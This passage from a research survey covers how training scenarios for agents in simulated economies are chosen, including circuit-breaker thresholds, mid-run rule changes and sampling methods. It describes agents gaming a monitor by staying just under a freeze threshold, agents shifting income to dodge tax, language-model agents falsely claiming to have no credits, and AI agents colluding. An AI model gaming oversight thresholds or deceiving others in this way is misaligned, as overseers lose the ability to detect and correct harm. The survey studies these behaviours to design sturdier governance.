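One SWARM scenario includes three "threshold dancers", agents scripted to keep their measured behaviour just within the freeze limit. They trade with two honest agents and three cautious ones. It had the highest welfare of the seven scenarios, at 355, but its toxicity was also high, at 0.353, and all five runs failed the success criteria Aiersilan and Savitt had set.

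The paper concludes that a fixed threshold creates a boundary for agents to exploit. The argument is plausible, but this scenario is weak evidence for it. The paper's discussion places the dancers just under a threshold of about 0.35, but the scenario set the breaker at 0.80 and was run with only that one threshold. A stronger test would move the threshold and check whether the dancers' harm moves with it, as it would for a trader whose proxy goal is to stay just under the limit.

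The restart rule also matters in a scenario where adversarial agents behave better for a short time after a freeze and then return to doing harm. After an early phase of exploitation, trading stopped completely in the later epochs. The scenario's toxicity was still an unremarkable 0.308, because the average covers only interactions that took place. Researchers who test a breaker therefore need to record how much of the run the market is open. A restart that depends on an investigation, as Tomašev and colleagues propose, might catch agents that improve only briefly, but it could also keep honest agents out for longer.

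### A threshold depends on its time window

In *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges*, Mizuta and Yagi (2023) ran a much larger sweep. They simulated 1,000 traders and one share with a fair value of 10,000. For part of each run, 15 per cent of orders turned into mistaken sales at the best available price. As the price fell, traders also began selling to limit their losses.

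The breaker compared the current price with the price a set number of steps earlier and halted trading if the difference exceeded a threshold. Mizuta and Yagi tested seven thresholds with five time windows, running each of the 35 combinations 100 times. The table shows the average price fall for some of these combinations.

| Threshold | Window of 1,000 steps | Window of 5,000 steps | Window of 20,000 steps |
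|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 702 | 266 | 105 |
| 200 | 1,954 | 821 | 407 |
| 500 | 2,054 | 2,038 | 503 |
| 1,000 | 2,054 | 2,054 | 1,006 |

Without a breaker, the price fell by about 0.052 per step. Over 5,000 steps that is a fall of 260, which a threshold of 500 misses. Over 20,000 steps it is a fall of 1,040, which the same threshold catches. The condition for catching a steady fall is

threshold / window < speed of the fall.

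Six of the 35 settings gave exactly the same average fall, 2,054, presumably because the breaker never tripped. A designer who varies the threshold but keeps the window short may again be repeating one scenario.

The effect also depends on what the breaker does when it triggers. Mizuta and Yagi also tested a price limit, which restricts the prices of new orders but lets trading continue. With long windows, it worked about as well as a halt in most settings. With short windows, it was often worse, because unfilled sell orders accumulated at many different prices and blocked the recovery.

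Tightening the threshold reduced the fall or left it unchanged for every window in this model, so anyone tuning a breaker in it would choose the tightest one available. But the experiment measured only the depth of the fall and did not account for lost trading. The simulated traders also never changed their orders in response to an approaching halt. Mizuta and Yagi limit their conclusions to single shares and to falls caused by mistaken orders.

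### Can a breaker cause the fall it is meant to stop?

Real traders who see a halt coming may sell early for fear of being unable to sell later, which pushes the price towards the threshold. Economists call this the magnet effect. In *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (1994), Subrahmanyam showed formally that a breaker can increase price swings by causing traders to bring their trades forward. When he added a second market, traders moved to the less active one, and liquidity and volatility moved with them.

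Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, showed that the effect can arise even among rational traders in a market with no other defects. Their model has two investors who disagree about the prospects of a share, and a breaker that closes the market for the rest of the day. It works as follows:

1. The more optimistic investor normally borrows to buy more of the share, and sells some if the news is bad.
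2. Once the market closes, selling is impossible, so holding shares with borrowed money risks default.
3. The optimist therefore has to stop borrowing by the time the breaker trips. The closing price then depends entirely on the pessimist's view, however little of the total wealth the pessimist owns.
4. The optimist anticipates this and starts selling earlier, which lowers the price and makes it more volatile as it nears the threshold.

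The effect is negligible when the price is far above the threshold and usually grows as the price falls towards it. Chen and colleagues therefore warn that a threshold chosen using data from a period without a breaker may be too tight, because such data will understate how often the breaker will trip.

A simple calculation shows how large that mistake can be. If a price moves at random with no trend, the probability that it falls by L per cent at some point in the day is about

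2Φ(−L/σ),

where σ is the daily volatility in per cent and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Suppose a regulator measures a volatility of 2 per cent and sets the threshold at 5 per cent. The expected probability of a halt is 1.2 per cent, or about one day in 80. If the breaker itself raises volatility to 2.5 per cent, the probability becomes 4.6 per cent, or one day in 22. The regulator has fitted a governance parameter to a market that stopped existing when the rule came in.

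Something like this may have happened in China. In January 2016, the securities regulator introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes if the main index fell 5 per cent and closed the market for the day if it fell 7 per cent. The index hit both thresholds on 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, reaching the second only seven minutes after trading resumed. It hit both again on 7 January, when the whole session lasted 30 minutes. The regulator suspended the rule that day.

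The narrow gap between the two thresholds may have been as much of a problem as their level. After the first halt, traders knew that a further fall of two percentage points would close the market until the next day. Something similar happened in the US on 27 October 1997, when a fall of 4.5 per cent halted trading for 30 minutes and a second breaker ended the day 24 minutes after the market reopened. The MWCB Working Group reports a consensus that those thresholds were too low, and a belief that setting them so close together may have added to the selling. Later US rules set them further apart.

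### The evidence against a magnet effect

We can't know how far prices would have fallen in either country without the breaker. Traders in China had just been through the crash of 2015, and bad news alone might explain the selling. Researchers also disagree about the magnet effect more generally. *A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets* (Sifat and Mohamad, 2020) lists 33 empirical studies, 21 of which found a magnet effect. Four of the nine studies of China found one, and the two that used data from 2016 reached opposite conclusions.

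Some studies, including early work on US Treasury bond futures, find that prices move away from a threshold. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) also reports a calming effect. Many studies on both sides of the question examine price limits on single shares, which let trading continue within a range, so their results don't transfer directly to market-wide halts.

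The four US trading halts of March 2020 offer some evidence against the magnet effect. Each followed a 7 per cent fall in the index. After trading resumed, the index fell further, to lows between 8.0 and 12.2 per cent below the previous close, but it never reached the 13 per cent threshold. If that threshold had attracted prices strongly, the index might have reached it on at least one of the four days. The MWCB Working Group concluded that the evidence did not support a magnet effect at 7 or 13 per cent, and drew no conclusion about 20 per cent. Research by the World Federation of Exchanges found that traders tended to hold back just before the halts, which does not look like panic. Exchanges took part in the first study and their industry body produced the second, but the observations still deserve weight.

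The published version of the theoretical paper, *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024), includes evidence on the other side. Vereckey, in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, reports that this evidence comes from US index futures from 2013 to 2020. As prices neared the threshold, volatility rose at an increasing rate, trading increased and further falls became more likely. This fits the paper's model, though bad news can also produce volatile markets and heavy trading. The published paper is less negative about breakers than the 2017 version and finds that they can raise or lower welfare. A halt may also help by interrupting a run, in which each trader sells because others are selling. *Circuit breakers and market runs* (Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter, 2024) describes breakers as the standard tool for this.

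A magnet effect is therefore a real possibility in some markets, but not every breaker produces one. According to Sifat and Mohamad, the question is hard to settle mainly because nobody can observe the same day both with and without a breaker.

In a simulated economy, researchers can train one set of agents with the circuit breaker and another without it, then run both with the same random seeds. The training is essential because agents that have never experienced the breaker have no reason to anticipate it. Switching off the breaker for scripted agents would show the effect of the halts themselves, but not how agents change their behavior when they fear one.

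### Which thresholds should a training set include?

It makes sense to choose thresholds by how often they trip the breaker. Chen recommends setting a stock market's threshold in relation to its volatility, and the same principle applies to training. A threshold of 5 per cent is loose in a calm market and tight in a turbulent one. The range of thresholds should run from one that rarely trips the breaker to one that sometimes stops well-behaved agents, and some runs should have no breaker. In the SWARM sweep, 0.20 and 0.65 roughly mark the two ends of that range.

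A threshold that looks redundant may still be needed. With SWARM's scripted agents, a threshold of 0.80 added nothing to one of 0.65, but it could expose an agent that had learned to stay just under the limit. Researchers can drop a threshold as a duplicate only after checking the agents they have trained, and they may need to check again as training continues.

Evenly spaced thresholds put too many runs where outcomes stay the same and too few where they change a lot. In SWARM, toxicity fell and rose again between thresholds of 0.20 and 0.50, with only one setting tested in between. Adding 0.25, 0.30, 0.40 and 0.45 would be more useful than adding anything between 0.65 and 0.80. In a tiered breaker, the gap between thresholds needs to vary separately from their level. Pairs at 5 and 7 per cent and at 5 and 11 per cent have the same first threshold but give traders very different reasons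 to sell after the first halt. The time window, the length of the halt and the restart rule also need to vary, because each can change the effect of a given threshold.

Stock exchanges publish their circuit-breaker thresholds. For agent markets, Tomašev and colleagues recommend withholding details of the monitoring system from participants so that they can't game it. Subrahmanyam, whose work Sifat and Mohamad review, similarly suggests adding some randomness to halts so that informed traders can't time their withdrawal from the market.

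Hiding a threshold does little if it never changes, because an agent that has been frozen several times can learn roughly where it is. If the threshold is hidden and also varies between runs, the agent has to leave a safety margin or pay attention to the harm itself. This is harder and may make agents so cautious that they turn down useful trade. Agents trained with visible thresholds learn to adjust to a published rule, but they can also easily learn to stay just below whatever number they see. If an agent may enter both kinds of market, its training set should include runs with hidden, varying thresholds and runs with visible ones.

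## What happens when the rules change during a run?

An agent that copes with many different rules, each fixed for a whole run, may still fail when one rule replaces another halfway through. It has to notice the change, work out the new rule and act on it, while still holding the stock, debts and habits it built up under the old one.

We can write a governance parameter, such as a tax rate, as θ(t), its value at step t. In a sudden shift, it jumps at a change point τ:

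θ(t) = θ₀ when t < τ, and θ₁ when t ≥ τ.

In a gradual shift lasting d steps, it moves in a straight line, so that from τ onwards

θ(t) = θ₀ + (θ₁ − θ₀) · min(1, (t − τ)/d).

A reversible shift has a second change point, at which the parameter returns to θ₀.

### Kinds of shift

Designers can announce a shift to the agents or hide it. *EconAI* (2026) announced one by adding one item to every agent's prompt, the US declaration of a national emergency over COVID-19 in March 2020. The experiment changed nothing else and gave the agents no figures. Households began saving as a precaution, and unemployment rose sharply. Unemployment stayed higher through 2021 than in a run without the notice. Real labour markets also recovered slowly, but language models were trained on text about what followed March 2020, so the agents may have been recalling history instead of reasoning about an emergency. An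 invented emergency would be a better test of their reasoning.

Some shifts are temporary, like the simulated epidemic in *Economic World Model* (2026), which cut hours worked to 88 per cent of planned hours and lowered productivity by about 6 per cent in 2020. Both effects stopped in 2021. A language model set tax policy, either unaided or after trying out candidate policies in a model of the economy. Trying them out first raised its score by 6.13 per cent without the epidemic and 6.55 per cent with it, but this comparison covers only an epidemic of one size in one year. Other shifts are permanent, like the falling capacity of Rehm's fishery.

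Reversing a rule change does not always reverse its effects. In the five-firm market, a bankrupt firm never returns, so cancelling a tax rise after a month would not bring back the firms it had bankrupted.

Researchers impose most rule changes from outside the simulation, but a learning government can also change the rules, and agents can change them by voting. *An Adaptive, Data-Integrated Agent-Based Modeling Framework for Explainable and Contestable Policy Design* (Garrone, 2025) classifies simulations by whether the agents adapt and whether the rules adapt, which gives four combinations. Simulations where both adapt are the hardest to study, because each side's best choice keeps changing as the other adapts.

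### What a policy needs in order to respond

The simplest way to let a policy respond to a new rule is to include the rule in the agent's observations. If the rule is hidden, the agent needs memory to infer it.

Suppose the probability of an audit rises from 0.10 to 0.25 without notice. An agent that sees only whether its latest deal was audited can't tell which rate applies, because audits happen under both. An agent with a memory can add up the evidence. Each audit multiplies the odds in favour of the higher rate by 0.25/0.10 = 2.5, and each deal without an audit multiplies them by 0.75/0.90 = 0.833. Once the rate is 0.25, the average gain in log odds per deal is

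0.25 · ln 2.5 + 0.75 · ln 0.833 ≈ 0.092.

Being 95 per cent sure means odds of 19 to 1, so an agent that starts from even odds needs about ln 19 / 0.092 ≈ 32 deals. If the rate had jumped to 0.90, two deals would usually have been enough.

If the designers reverse the hidden rise after 20 deals, even an ideal agent will often miss the reversal. A low score in that scenario is weak evidence about the policy, so designers should compare the score with the best that an agent with the same information could achieve.

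An agent that has a memory may not use it. When Regmi and colleagues deleted the memories of the language-model agents in their simulated town, none of the outcomes they measured changed detectably. Agents like these might not notice a hidden rule change unless it showed up in their current surroundings.

Agents can also learn from the pattern of past changes. In Garrone's framework, agents update their beliefs about the policy with each change, so an agent that has seen three tax rises may prepare for a fourth. This helps if taxes do follow trends, but misleads the agent if the trend arose by chance in the training runs.

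### A shift at step 500 teaches a timetable

Suppose every training run lasts 1,000 steps and a visible tax always rises at step 500. At least three policies would earn the same reward:

- A clock policy switches to high-tax behaviour at step 500, whatever the tax is.
- A one-switch policy changes its behaviour the first time the tax changes, and never again.
- A rule-following policy always acts on the current tax.

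The table shows for how many steps each one would behave as if the wrong tax applied.

| Test run | Clock | One-switch | Rule-following |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise at step 500 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rise at step 300 | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| No rise | 500 | 0 | 0 |
| Rise at step 500, reversed at step 700 | 300 | 300 | 0 |

Random timing and runs without a shift both penalise the clock policy, but only a reversal penalises the one-switch policy. The direction of the change also has to vary, because if the tax only ever rises, an agent can learn that any change means a higher tax.

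A randomly timed shift can still be partly predictable. If designers draw the change point uniformly between steps 100 and 900, the chance of a shift in the next 50 steps is about 6 per cent at step 100. If the shift has not come by step 850, it is certain within the next 50 steps. An agent could learn to grow more cautious as the run goes on. Designers can avoid this by giving every step the same small probability of a shift. With a probability of 1 in 500, about 13.5 per cent of 1,000-step runs have no shift, so this method also supplies the no-shift runs.

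Even without a step counter in its observations, an agent with a memory can count steps, and it may be able to estimate roughly how late it is from its accumulated wealth. It has more incentive to track time when the rule is hidden, because an agent that knows the date of the audit change avoids those 32 deals of uncertainty.

Some timetables are worth learning, though. Real tax years start on known dates, and an agent that ignored them would handle its taxes poorly. Designers should randomise only the dates that would be unpredictable in deployment.

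### The Lucas critique

A government that changes a rule needs to predict how people will respond to it. The economist Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), argued that the usual way of making such predictions was unsound. Economists described the economy with an equation like

y(t+1) = F( y(t), x(t), b, e(t) ),

where y is the state of the economy, x includes the government's policy, e is chance, and b is a set of numbers estimated from past data. To compare two policies, they put each of them into x and ran the equation forward with F and b unchanged.

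Lucas objected that a new policy also changes F and b. They summarise people's decisions, which depend on what people expect, and those expectations depend on the policy. Better data would not solve the problem, because the equation could be exactly right under the old policy and wrong under the new one. A good record of short-term forecasts also does not show that an equation can be trusted to compare policies.

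One of his examples concerns household spending. Suppose households spend a fraction k of their permanent income, the part they expect to last. When an economist measures how much spending rises with income, the answer is

k · Var(permanent) / [ Var(permanent) + Var(temporary) ],

where Var is the variance of each part of income. With k = 0.9 and variances of 9 and 1, households appear to spend 81 of every extra 100. If the government then starts adjusting taxes every year to steady the economy, more of the variation in income becomes temporary. Raise that variance to 9, and the measured figure falls to 45. The households still spend the same fraction of their permanent income. But a minister who relied on the old figure to plan a rebate would have expected almost twice as much spending.

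Researchers make the same mistake in a simulated economy if they train agents under one rule, freeze them, and then test a new rule on them. The test measures how agents trained under the old rule behave under the new one, not how they would behave after adapting to it. The regulator in the previous section made this mistake by setting a circuit breaker based on volatility measured without one.

Retraining the agents under every candidate rule avoids the problem but takes a lot of computing. Training one policy across many visible values of the rule takes less. The timing of measurements matters with either method. Lucas expected people to adapt slowly in most cases, so results from just after a shift may differ a good deal from later ones.

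### The AI Economist

The AI Economist, from the software company Salesforce, was the best-known early attempt to let simulated agents and a government adapt to each other. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020) introduced a version in which four agents gathered wood and stone, traded them and built houses for coins. A run had ten tax years of 100 steps each. At the start of each year, a planner, which was a neural network like the agents, set the tax rates for seven income brackets, and the program shared the revenue equally among the agents. Each agent's utility rose with its coins and fell with its labour. The planner's objective was to maximise equality multiplied by productivity, with productivity measured as total earnings.

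A second version, by Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021), in *The AI Economist*, used this training sequence:

1. The agents learned the game without taxes. Labour cost them little at first, so that they did not conclude that it was best to do nothing.
2. Taxes began, with a cap on the rates that rose gradually from 10 to 100 per cent. The planner's choices were highly random at this stage, which taught the agents to respond to whatever rates they observed.
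3. The planner's choices became less random as it learned to raise social welfare, and the agents went on learning alongside it.

The random stage is domain randomisation with a visible rule. Its extra randomness faded over the first 50 million of a billion training steps. The agents spent most of the remaining steps with rates that the planner favoured, and may have become worse at handling others.

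In the 2020 version, the planner's taxes scored 16 per cent higher than the Saez tax, a standard formula from economic theory. Compared with no taxes, they raised equality by 47 per cent and lowered productivity by 11 per cent. In the 2021 version, they beat the Saez tax by 12 per cent with four agents and 8.6 per cent with ten. These are averages over ten seeds.

The smaller lead may partly reflect a stronger Saez baseline. The Saez formula needs an elasticity, which measures how strongly incomes respond to tax. In 2021, the researchers tried many values and kept the best, about 3. A standard regression on the agents' past incomes would have given 0.87, so past behaviour was again a poor guide to policy, though for a different reason from the one Lucas gave. The researchers attribute much of the difference to trade. When the best builder pays more tax, it buys less wood and stone, so the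 gatherers' incomes fall too.

The agents also learned to reduce their tax by shifting income between years. Suppose the rate is 40 per cent on the first 100 coins earned in a year and 10 per cent above that. An agent that earns 100 coins in each of two years pays 80 in total. If it earns 200 in one year and nothing in the next, it pays 50. High earners learned to alternate between high-income and low-income years under both the planner's taxes and the Saez tax, and the planner's taxes still performed better.

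### Did the taxes work anywhere else?

The 2021 results cover six scenarios, which differ in the map, the number of agents and who starts near the resources. The researchers scored each planner in the same scenario they trained it in, so the results do not measure a generalisation gap, though they suggest there would be one. Under one of the planner's goals, it taxed incomes of 204 to 510 coins less heavily than low incomes if the two most skilled builders started in the rich half of the map, and more heavily if they did not. Zheng and colleagues interpret such differences as evidence that the system adapts to its environment. The differences could equally mean that a tax schedule learned in one scenario would do badly in another, but nobody tested this by swapping the schedules.

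The 2020 version did test one learned tax schedule outside the training conditions, on people recruited online and paid according to their results. The researchers applied the schedule without further training. They switched off trading, and they divided the income brackets by three because people earned less than the AI agents. In 51 games with 58 participants, the schedule did about as well as the Saez tax on equality multiplied by productivity, and better than no tax. In a second batch of 60 games, it beat all the alternatives on a welfare measure that gives poorer players more weight.

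The result is encouraging, since both the players and some of the rules were new. But the 16 per cent lead over the Saez tax on the planner's goal did not carry over. The researchers mention that schedules from more random planners transferred less well, so they may have chosen this one partly for how well it transferred. The participants also faced a fixed schedule, so the test doesn't show how people respond when a learning planner changes their taxes every year.

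Zheng and colleagues claim that the AI Economist is not subject to the Lucas critique because its agents adapt to the planner. The claim is fair for taxes like those the agents trained with, but it doesn't extend to a new kind of rule, such as a tax on wealth, or to people who respond differently from the agents.

Later work has been more cautious. Mi and colleagues, as described in the first section, doubted that what the system learned would transfer to real conditions. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, warns that reinforcement learning is sensitive to its settings and can arrive at a poor policy without any sign that something is wrong. This is a particular danger when a planner and its agents learn together. If the agents never find a good response to some tax, that tax will look worse than it is, and the planner will avoid it.

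### ADAGE: adaptation as a two-level game

Evans, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *ADAGE*, turned the AI Economist's design into a general method. They describe it as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and followers respond. The leader chooses θ, which might be a tax rate or some other feature of the environment. Each follower has a policy π(a | o, θ̂), where a is its action, o is what it observes of the economy, and θ̂ is what it observes of θ. A solution is a pair of policies, one for the leader and one for the followers, such that

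- no follower could do better, given the leader's policy, and
- the leader could not do better, given that the followers will respond to whatever it chooses.

In practice, the two sides take turns improving in small steps, and Evans and colleagues do not prove that this process always reaches a solution.

In one experiment, the followers were traders deciding at each step whether to enter a market with room for C of them. Staying out paid 1, and entering paid 1 + 2(C − D), where D was the number who entered. With room for 10, each entrant earned 5 if eight entered and lost 3 if twelve did. Traders therefore tended to enter and leave in crowds. The leader could tax traders up to 10 per cent of their payoff for changing position, and the traders could see the current tax. The leader's reward was higher when the number of entrants was steadier.

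With the tax, the standard deviation of the number of entrants was lower in seven of the nine market sizes tested. A second measure, the average percentage change from step to step, was lower in six of nine. This is modest evidence, because if the tax made no difference, a lower standard deviation in at least seven of nine sizes would still occur by chance about 9 per cent of the time. The comparison was also with no tax, so we can't tell whether changing the tax during the run worked better than a constant tax would have.

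In another experiment, a dealer learned to balance profit against market share and could see a number that set the balance. A single policy matched five policies that had each trained on one balance. This supports showing agents the rule, but the tests used balances that were also in training, so they don't show whether the dealer could handle a new one.

### When the agents make the rules

When agents vote on rules, the designers no longer control when the rules change or what they become. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) ran five simulated towns for 15 days. Each town began with ten language-model agents, the same written constitution and the same resources, and agents that ran out of energy died. Agents could propose new rules at the town hall, and a proposal passed with 70 per cent of the vote.

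| Model running the agents | Votes in favour | New constitutional articles | Agents alive on day 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 32 | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 55–85% | 12 | 10 |
| Mixture of all four | about 55% | 15 | 3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | high, on few proposals | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | no votes cast | 0 | 0 |

Each row is a single run. Akkil and colleagues ran each town several times and say the general outcome was consistent, but they don't report the number of runs or how much the figures varied. They make no statistical claims about the models. The exact numbers deserve little weight, but the contrast between a town where everyone survived and one where everyone died within four days is harder to dismiss.

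The study does not show whether the new rules helped. The Claude town passed the most articles and had no violent crime, theft or arson, but it might have been just as peaceful without them. Rehm's fishery experiment is better suited to that question because it paired runs with and without laws. Akkil and colleagues also didn't measure whether agents obeyed the articles they had passed. In the Claude town, the researchers confirmed 18 cases of agents begging for credits while falsely claiming to have none, more than in any other town.

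Agents can also pass a rule without changing the simulation. In the mixed town, they voted to create a new member, and the town hall recorded the proposal as implemented. The agents wrote a welcome letter and spent days preparing, but the new member never appeared. Researchers studying voted shifts need to log both the votes and the value of θ(t) that the program actually applied.

Voting also makes models hard to compare, because each population ends up with different rules. Researchers could record the rule changes from one town and impose them on the same dates in another. If the second population also did well, that would be evidence that the rules contributed to the first population's success.

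Agents can also change who governs them. In Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis (2026), in *The Delegation Dilemma*, 30 agents chose whether to act alone or join a group that shared costs under a leader. The leader could exploit members for profit, at the risk that they would leave. Losing one member hardly matters to the leader of a large group, so the threat of leaving works only up to a certain group size m, given by

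m(m − 1) ≤ ακδᴸ / [ d(1 − δᴸ) ].

Suppose a group shares a cost of κ = 60, and its leader gains d = 1 per round from exploiting a member, who notices and leaves with probability α = 0.5. The game continues after each round with probability δ = 0.9. The largest group that can keep its leader from exploiting members then has 16 members if they may leave after every round, but only 7 if they must stay for L = 5 rounds before anyone may leave.

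In ten simulations, run as five matched pairs, no arrangement lasted. Agents gathered into large groups to save money, their leaders exploited them, and then members left and formed new groups. A scenario with a single scheduled shift would not prepare an agent for a government that keeps changing.

### Phase transitions

A small change in a rule usually has a small effect, but sometimes it changes how the whole economy behaves. Physicists call such a shift a phase transition, as when water freezes at a particular temperature. Gualdi, Tarzia and colleagues found one in a well-known simulated economy of firms, households and a bank (*Tipping points in macroeconomic Agent-Based models*, 2013).

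In that economy, firms that sell everything they make may expand, which often requires a loan, and firms with unsold goods may cut production, which does not. When the researchers raised the interest rate, firms borrowed less and hired more slowly but fired as quickly as before. Unemployment stayed low up to a certain rate, but above it production and demand collapsed and most people lost their jobs. A simpler version of the model produced the same sudden collapse, which the researchers traced to the imbalance between hiring and firing.

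Near the tipping point, small random disturbances could make the economy jump back and forth between the two states. Averages across runs are misleading there. If half the runs end with 5 per cent unemployment and half with 65 per cent, the average is 35 per cent, even though no run ended near that level. Researchers need more seeds near a transition than elsewhere, and should report how many runs ended in each state.

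Researchers also need more scenarios near a tipping point. Suppose an economy collapses at some unknown interest rate between 0 and 10 per cent. Eleven evenly spaced tests would locate the tipping point to within one percentage point. If the first six tests were two points apart and each of the other five halved the interval containing the collapse, they would locate it to within about 0.06 points. Each test near the tipping point would need several random seeds, but the total would still be far fewer runs than even spacing would need for the same precision. Gualdi and colleagues recommend mapping a model's phases before doing anything else with it, including fitting it to real data.

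The map shows which mid-run rule changes are likely to matter. If the tipping point is at an interest rate of 5 per cent, raising the rate from 1 to 2 per cent may do almost nothing, while raising it from 4.9 to 5.1 per cent may cause a collapse. A gradual shift can then have a sudden effect, and an agent that has only seen smooth responses to smooth changes will be unprepared. Training should include shifts that stop just short of the tipping point and shifts that cross it. It should also include reversals after a crossing, because returning the rule to its old value may not revive a collapsed economy.

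Rules about communication may have tipping points too. In a large random network, messages can spread widely only if agents have more than one contact each on average. With an average of 0.9 contacts, every connected cluster is a tiny part of the population, but with 1.5 the largest contains about 58 per cent. Jenkins argues in *Critical Mass* that collusion among AI agents similarly sustains itself once there are enough agents, links and capacity to communicate.

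A phase map is valid only for the agents that produced it. The firms in Gualdi and colleagues' model follow fixed rules, so the Lucas critique applies in full. Firms that learned to expect a credit squeeze might build up cash beforehand, which could move the tipping point or remove it. They might also all cut jobs at the first sign of trouble and bring on the collapse sooner. Researchers who train agents in such an economy therefore have to locate the tipping point again after training.

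## How should training scenarios be chosen?

The right method depends on how many parameters vary, how much compute each run takes and whether the designers already know which conditions are dangerous. With two or three parameters, they can test every combination of a few values. With ten, they have to sample, and a modest random sample will almost never contain the rare combinations that do the most damage. Adaptive methods search for those combinations during training, but they rely on estimates that can be badly wrong.

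### Changing one parameter at a time

In a one-at-a-time sweep, the researcher fixes a baseline scenario and varies one parameter at a time, returning each to its baseline value before changing the next. The SWARM test of five breaker thresholds was one such sweep. Six parameters with five values each need only 25 scenarios, including the baseline, and any change in the outcome has an obvious cause.

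Varying one setting at a time never tests two changes together. In the five-firm market, a firm that sells nothing goes bankrupt on day 51 if it starts with 500 in cash and on day 16 if it starts with 50. If a firm holds its price during a price war and sells nothing until the war ends, its survival therefore depends on both its starting cash and the length of the war.

| | War of 10 days | War of 45 days |
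|---|---|---|
| 500 in cash | Survives | Survives |
| 50 in cash | Survives | Bankrupt on day 16 |

A sweep that starts from the top left cell tests the three cells where the firm survives and misses the fourth, where it fails. The researcher would wrongly conclude that neither cash nor the length of the war matters.

Modellers sometimes choose two parameters together. *Eco3S* (2026), which simulates societies with language-model agents, chose the number of agents jointly with the probability that each one responds. It did so to limit computation, since the number of model calls rises with both. With 2,000 agents, it used a probability of 0.05, or about 100 responses at a time. It chose its settings from a few pilot tests, partly because they kept the main trends stable. This is reasonable for reproducing history, but it would steer a designer away from the scenarios where the trends break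 down.

### Grids and random draws

A factorial grid tests every combination of the chosen values, so it would include the bankrupt firm. But the number of scenarios grows quickly as parameters are added. With five values per parameter, three parameters give 125 scenarios and six give 15,625. Running each of those 15,625 scenarios with ten seeds would take 156,250 runs. *AMBER* (2026), a software tool for agent-based models, can generate such grids automatically, but it offers random search as an alternative for models with many parameters.

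In uniform random sampling, the program draws every parameter independently from its range for each scenario. A grid of 125 scenarios over three parameters tries only five values of each, while 125 random draws try 125 values of each. This helps when the designers don't know which parameter matters or where its effect changes.

If a range covers several orders of magnitude, log-uniform sampling usually makes more sense than uniform sampling. The program draws a number uniformly between the logarithms of the two limits and converts it back. Uniform draws of starting cash between 50 and 5,000 rarely produce a poor firm, but log-uniform draws put about half of all firms below 500.

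Some scenarios need more structure than independent parameter ranges can give. *Programmatic Modeling and Generation of Real-Time Strategic Soccer Environments for Reinforcement Learning* (Azad, Kim et al., 2022) specifies simulated football scenarios in SCENIC, a language in which a short program defines a distribution over the starting positions and behaviour of scripted players. A market designer could similarly specify a poor firm facing two rich rivals that match its every price cut. Anyone can then see how the training and test scenarios differ by reading the programs, which a list of random seeds would not show.

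### Latin hypercube sampling

Random draws leave gaps. After ten uniform draws, the chance that a given tenth of the range is still empty is 0.9¹⁰, or 35 per cent. Latin hypercube sampling, which *Age Group Sensitivity Analysis of Epidemic Models* (2025) traces to McKay and colleagues in 1979, removes these gaps:

1. Choose the number of scenarios, S.
2. Divide each parameter's range into S intervals of equal probability.
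3. Draw one value from each interval.
4. Shuffle each parameter's values separately, then combine the first value of every parameter into scenario 1, the second into scenario 2, and so on.

Here is a possible result for four scenarios, with taxes from 0 to 8 per cent, breaker thresholds from 0.20 to 0.80 and audit probabilities from 0 to 0.40.

| Scenario | Tax | Breaker threshold | Audit probability |
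|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1% | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.8% | 0.71 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 7.4% | 0.46 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 2.9% | 0.58 | 0.26 |

Every quarter of every range appears exactly once. Modellers still use the method when each run takes a lot of computing time. For example, *Modelling sexual partnership dynamics and population heterogeneities in agent-based dynamic network models* (2026) used it to calibrate a simulation of how partnerships form and end.

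### The arithmetic of rare combinations

Suppose that a market collapses only if cash is very low, the breaker is very tight and demand is very weak, with each parameter in its most extreme 5 per cent. If the three are independent, the chance per run is

0.05³ = 0.000125,

or one run in 8,000. The number of runs n needed for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one collapse satisfies

1 − (1 − 0.000125)ⁿ = 0.95,

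which gives n ≈ 24,000. A designer who stopped at 8,000 runs would have only a 63 per cent chance. Even one case teaches an agent very little, and a 95 per cent chance of ten cases takes about 126,000 runs. In the maze experiments by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, random sampling corrected a wrong goal only when 1 to 10 per cent of mazes exposed it, roughly 100 to 1,000 times the frequency of this collapse.

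Latin hypercube sampling does not make it more likely that one scenario will combine all three extremes. With 20 scenarios, it guarantees that each parameter falls in its extreme 5 per cent exactly once. But the chance that all three do so in the same scenario is 1/20 × 1/20, or 0.25 per cent, the same as with 20 ordinary random draws.

The parameters may also not be independent. Suppose one run in ten is a recession, in which each parameter has a 30 per cent chance of being extreme, compared with 2.2 per cent in other runs. Each parameter is still extreme in about 5 per cent of runs overall, but all three are extreme in one run in 370, about 22 times as often as if they were independent. A designer who matches each parameter's overall frequency but samples the parameters independently can therefore make crises far too rare.

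The direct remedy is to oversample the extremes. The program might draw all three parameters from their extreme ranges in 10 per cent of runs and sample normally in the rest. Then 29 runs are enough for a 95 per cent chance of a collapse. The researcher can still recover the average score under the original distribution, p, by weighting each result from the new distribution, q, by p(θ)/q(θ). A run with all three parameters in their extreme ranges counts as about 0.00125 of a run, and any other run counts as 1.11.

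Reserving 10 per cent of the runs for a dangerous combination of three parameters works only if someone has already identified that combination. With 20 parameters there are 1,140 possible sets of three, and the designers can't give each of them 10 per cent of the runs.

### Choosing scenarios by regret

Adaptive methods use the policy's results to choose its next training scenarios. Researchers call this unsupervised environment design, and most of its methods select scenarios with high regret, where the policy falls furthest short of the best achievable return. This excludes unsolvable scenarios, because no policy could do better in them.

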